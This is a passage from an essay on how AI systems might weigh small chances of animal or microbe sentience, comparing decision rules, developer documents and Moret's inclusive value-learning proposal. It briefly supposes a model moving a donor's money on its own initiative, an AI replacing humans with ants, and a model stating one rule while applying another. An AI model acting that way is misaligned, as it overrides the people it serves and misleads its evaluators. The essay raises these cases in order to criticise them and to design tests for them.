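A related argument would lower the probability assigned to microbes being sentient. If Earth's 10^30 or so microbes are all sentient, fewer than one in 10^20 sentient beings is human. Someone who reasons as if they were a random sentient being could therefore take being human as strong evidence that microbes are not sentient. This evidence would roughly cancel the effect of the microbes' numbers on expected welfare.

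But the same reasoning would make insect sentience about a billion times less likely just because there are 10^19 insects. It also isn't clear that people should compare themselves with all sentient beings. If the comparison includes only beings that can wonder what kind of being they are, it excludes bacteria, and the evidence against microbe sentience disappears.

### Four rules and four rankings

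Suppose an AI system has the budget for only one of four actions, which would help humans, caridean shrimp, soil nematodes or bacteria. The inputs in the table are invented and chosen so that each rule picks a different action. One unit is the benefit to one human.

| Group | Number helped | Credence | Benefit each if sentient | Expected welfare | With a 1-in-1,000 cutoff | Sentience candidates only | Credence squared |
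|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | **2,000** |
| Caridean shrimp | 10^8 | 0.1 | 10^-3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | **10,000** | 1,000 |
| Nematodes | 10^13 | 0.01 | 10^-6 | 100,000 | **100,000** | 0 | 1,000 |
| Bacteria | 10^20 | 10^-6 | 10^-8 | **1,000,000** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Plain expected welfare ranks bacteria first. The cutoff excludes bacteria, so nematodes rank first. Birch's evidence bar excludes nematodes too, which puts shrimp first, although Birch himself would not then multiply credences by numbers of animals. A donor who dislikes achieving nothing might square the credences, which puts humans first. All four columns use the same facts and credences, so only the rule for handling small credences changes which group ranks first.

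Changes to the inputs could also reverse some of these results. If the benefit to each bacterium were a hundred times smaller, nematodes would rank first under plain expected welfare. With squared credences, raising the credence for shrimp from 10 to 15 percent would give them 2,250 units and put them ahead of humans. Raising the credence for nematodes from 1 to 1.5 percent would do the same for nematodes. Better studies might correct errors in these inputs, but we can't learn whether to square credences by studying shrimp or nematodes.

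A designer who was unsure which rule to use might have the system average all four, weighting each by the designer's confidence in it. Plain expected welfare would then have a great deal of influence because it produces the largest numbers, which is Duffy's objection to Grilo's way of combining moral theories. If the other three rules shared the remaining weight equally, the system would choose bacteria whenever plain expected welfare had a weight above about 3.6 percent. Plain expected welfare could therefore decide the result even if the designer were more than 95 percent confident that it was wrong.

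The designer could instead give each rule one vote on every pair of actions. Bacteria would lose to humans and shrimp by three votes to one. Shrimp would beat humans three to one, nematodes would beat shrimp two to one with one tie, and humans would draw with nematodes. Voting therefore stops the largest numbers from determining every result, but in this case no action beats all the others.

### Searching widely and acting often

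An AI system could compare thousands of possible beneficiaries, whereas a human adviser might compare a dozen charities. The more beneficiaries the system compares, the more likely it is to have overestimated the value of helping the one it ranks first.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of microbe, and helping any one of them would actually produce 100 units of expected welfare. The system's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, which is modest given that published credences in bacterial sentience differ by a factor of 460,000. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about three million times too high. The system will therefore value helping that microbe at about 300 million units, far more than anything in the table, even though helping any of the others would produce just as much expected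 welfare.

The usual correction, which Savoie took from Karnofsky, is to let a rough estimate change our beliefs only a little. For microbes, though, the designer would have to guess what to believe before seeing the estimate.

A system that handles millions of requests also has to judge its small risks together, as drivers do when they wear seat belts because of the risk over many trips. Its designers would need to apply any cutoff for ignoring small probabilities to the combined risk from everything the system does, including the work of all its copies.

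### What developers publish

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the revision of 29 October 2026, says the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

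A shrimp could be one of "those affected" if it feels pain. But these two values don't imply how likely sentience must be before an animal counts, or any limit on how much its numbers can matter. A system could attend carefully to everyone affected and still use any of the rules in the table.

The other values make it less likely that a model would act on such a ranking without asking. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". Under the Spec, the model should bring up relevant information and overlooked consequences, then leave the decision to people. By that standard, a model would overstep if it moved a donor's money from malaria nets to microbes on its own initiative. It would do better to show the donor how the ranking changes with the rule. This protects the donor's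 right to choose, but a donor who doesn't care about shrimp could still disregard their welfare.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases. A donor's choice between helping humans and helping nematodes would be a useful hard case, because respecting the donor's wishes might not settle which estimate the model should present first.

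Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should default to inaction if two of the document's highest-level principles conflict. This rule needs no calculation. An expected-welfare calculation ranks doing nothing along with every other action, and in Clatterbuck's shrimp example it was the worst one. The two approaches could therefore disagree even about what a cautious system would do.

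Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the constitution expresses uncertainty about whether Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". The Decoder quotes the company as unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter morally) and, if so, how much weight its interests would deserve. Anthropic considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution".

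This is close to Birch's idea of a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore. The phrase "live enough" implies a threshold but specifies neither a number for it nor how much caution is enough. The level of caution matters a lot for a system that can run in many copies at once.

Anthropic says it generally prefers broad principles to mechanical rules because models have to deal with situations nobody anticipated. It keeps strict rules for a few especially dangerous behaviours, and recognises that such rules are more predictable and easier to test. Probability cutoffs involve the same trade-off. A model with a fixed cutoff would treat two almost identical credences very differently, but outsiders could check whether it had applied the cutoff correctly. A model that used its judgement could avoid this, but it might put shrimp first in one conversation and humans first in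 the next.

Some advocates want developers to take a more explicit position. Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* argues that alignment is never neutral, because somebody always decides which values a system learns. It says that training a model to avoid racism and sexism but not to consider animal suffering assumes that people can ignore animals' interests. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* predicts that AI systems will eventually make most decisions about animals, so choosing the values they learn before then could be the last chance to influence how animals fare. It describes the goal as teaching AI to give "appropriate moral weight", but people who share that goal could still disagree about whether a nematode's weight should be a millionth of a human's or zero.

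### Letting every sentient being's interests shape the goal

Another approach is to let an AI system work out the right values for itself. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligent AI would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The designers could then leave the choice of a rule for small chances of sentience to humanity's better-informed judgement.

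In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret objects that this plan consults only humans who exist now. He proposes a version that directly includes the interests of all sentient beings, such as wild and farmed animals and any digital minds people create in the future.

Moret compares the original plan to one that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. Nobody would accept the men-only plan when a more inclusive one was available, even if men might, on reflection, care equally about women. He thinks animals face a greater risk than the people left out in these examples, because humans generally care less about animals than about each other, and factory farming shows how badly humans can treat animals.

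Moret also worries about suffering on an astronomical scale. A civilisation that spread through space might take wild animals with it, or run detailed simulations of nature in which animals suffer. A superintelligent AI might create huge numbers of sentient subprograms to help it control its own workings. Moret argues that even a small chance of such outcomes is a very strong reason to prefer his plan, though he allows that other reasons might outweigh it.

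One possible reply is that humans who reflected for long enough would give animals the concern they deserve. Moret cites a different objection from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than humans do. Moret answers that someone has to decide for the AI whose interests to include, how to identify them and how to combine them, and that the original plan already settles the first question by including only humans.

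His own plan requires the same decisions about nematodes and bacteria. If it counts every being with any chance of sentience, it includes bacteria from the start. If it counts only beings with a realistic chance, the designers have to choose a threshold before the AI has done any of the reflection that was supposed to guide that choice.

It is also hard to say what a nematode would want if it knew more and thought faster, since a creature that understood its situation would no longer be much like a nematode. Designers would probably have to use its welfare instead of its wishes, and would then need to estimate its welfare range.

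In an online discussion of the paper, a critic raised the problem of small species that can become very numerous. An ant needs about one ten-millionth of the resources a human does. Unless each human counts for about ten million times as much as an ant, an AI maximizing value from limited resources would replace humans with ants. Moret replied that sentience entitles a being to some consideration, though not necessarily as much as a human, but he later said he found the worry significantly more pressing than before.

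On Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's figures for insects, an ant has a 10 percent chance of having a millionth of a human's sentience. Its expected weight is one ten-millionth of a human's, so ten million ants count for exactly as much as one human. A human has roughly 10^17 times the mass of a bacterium. If resource needs are proportional to mass, the resources that support one person could support 10^17 bacteria, and at Tomasik's discount of 10^-12 those bacteria would count for as much as 100,000 people.

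The critic suggested making moral weight roughly proportional to body weight or resource needs, but admitted that this is hard to defend except by its results. Another suggestion was to give each species a similar total moral weight and divide it among its members. But there are at least a million insect species and only one human species, so insects would together outweigh humans by about a million to one. An individual animal would also matter less whenever its species' population grew, even if its pain stayed the same.

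Defenders of Moret's plan can say that a superintelligent AI might find ways to satisfy everyone, so humans and ants would never have to compete. That is a reasonable hope if the plan counts only beings who already exist. If it also counts beings who could exist, there will always be a use for more resources, and the AI will still have to choose between supporting another person and ten million more ants.

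### Finding out which rule a system uses

A model trained on a lot of philosophy can describe all these rules, but its descriptions may not show which one it would follow. A tester could learn more by giving the model a series of choices and changing one factor at a time.

Suppose one option always gives 1,000 humans one unit of welfare each. The other helps animals that would each gain a thousandth of a unit if they were sentient. The tester lowers the credence that the animals are sentient and raises their number, keeping their total expected gain at 2,000 units.

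| Credence | Number of animals | Expected welfare | 1-in-1,000 cutoff | Squared credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20 million | Animals | Animals | Humans |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 billion | Animals | Humans | Humans |
| 1 in 10 million | 20 trillion | Animals | Humans | Humans |

A system that always chose humans might be squaring credences, or it might just favour humans. Raising the number of animals in the first row to 500 million would help distinguish these explanations, because the animals would then be worth 5,000 units even if the credence were squared. A system that still chose humans would have to be using a harsher discount or favouring humans for some other reason.

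The tester could also keep the numbers fixed and change only the subject, from crabs to bacteria to a computer program. A system that relied only on the stated numbers would give the same answer each time. One that required evidence of sentience might accept the stated credence for crabs and reject it for bacteria. That could be sensible, but it could also reflect a bias towards familiar animals, so the tester would need to ask the system what evidence would change its answer and then supply it.

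Direct questions may not be enough, because a system could defend one rule in conversation and apply another when doing a task. The tester could hide the same choices in an ordinary task, such as ranking a hundred grant applications, and repeat it with the applications in a different order. If the shrimp project moved from first place to last when only the order changed, the system would not be applying any of these rules consistently.
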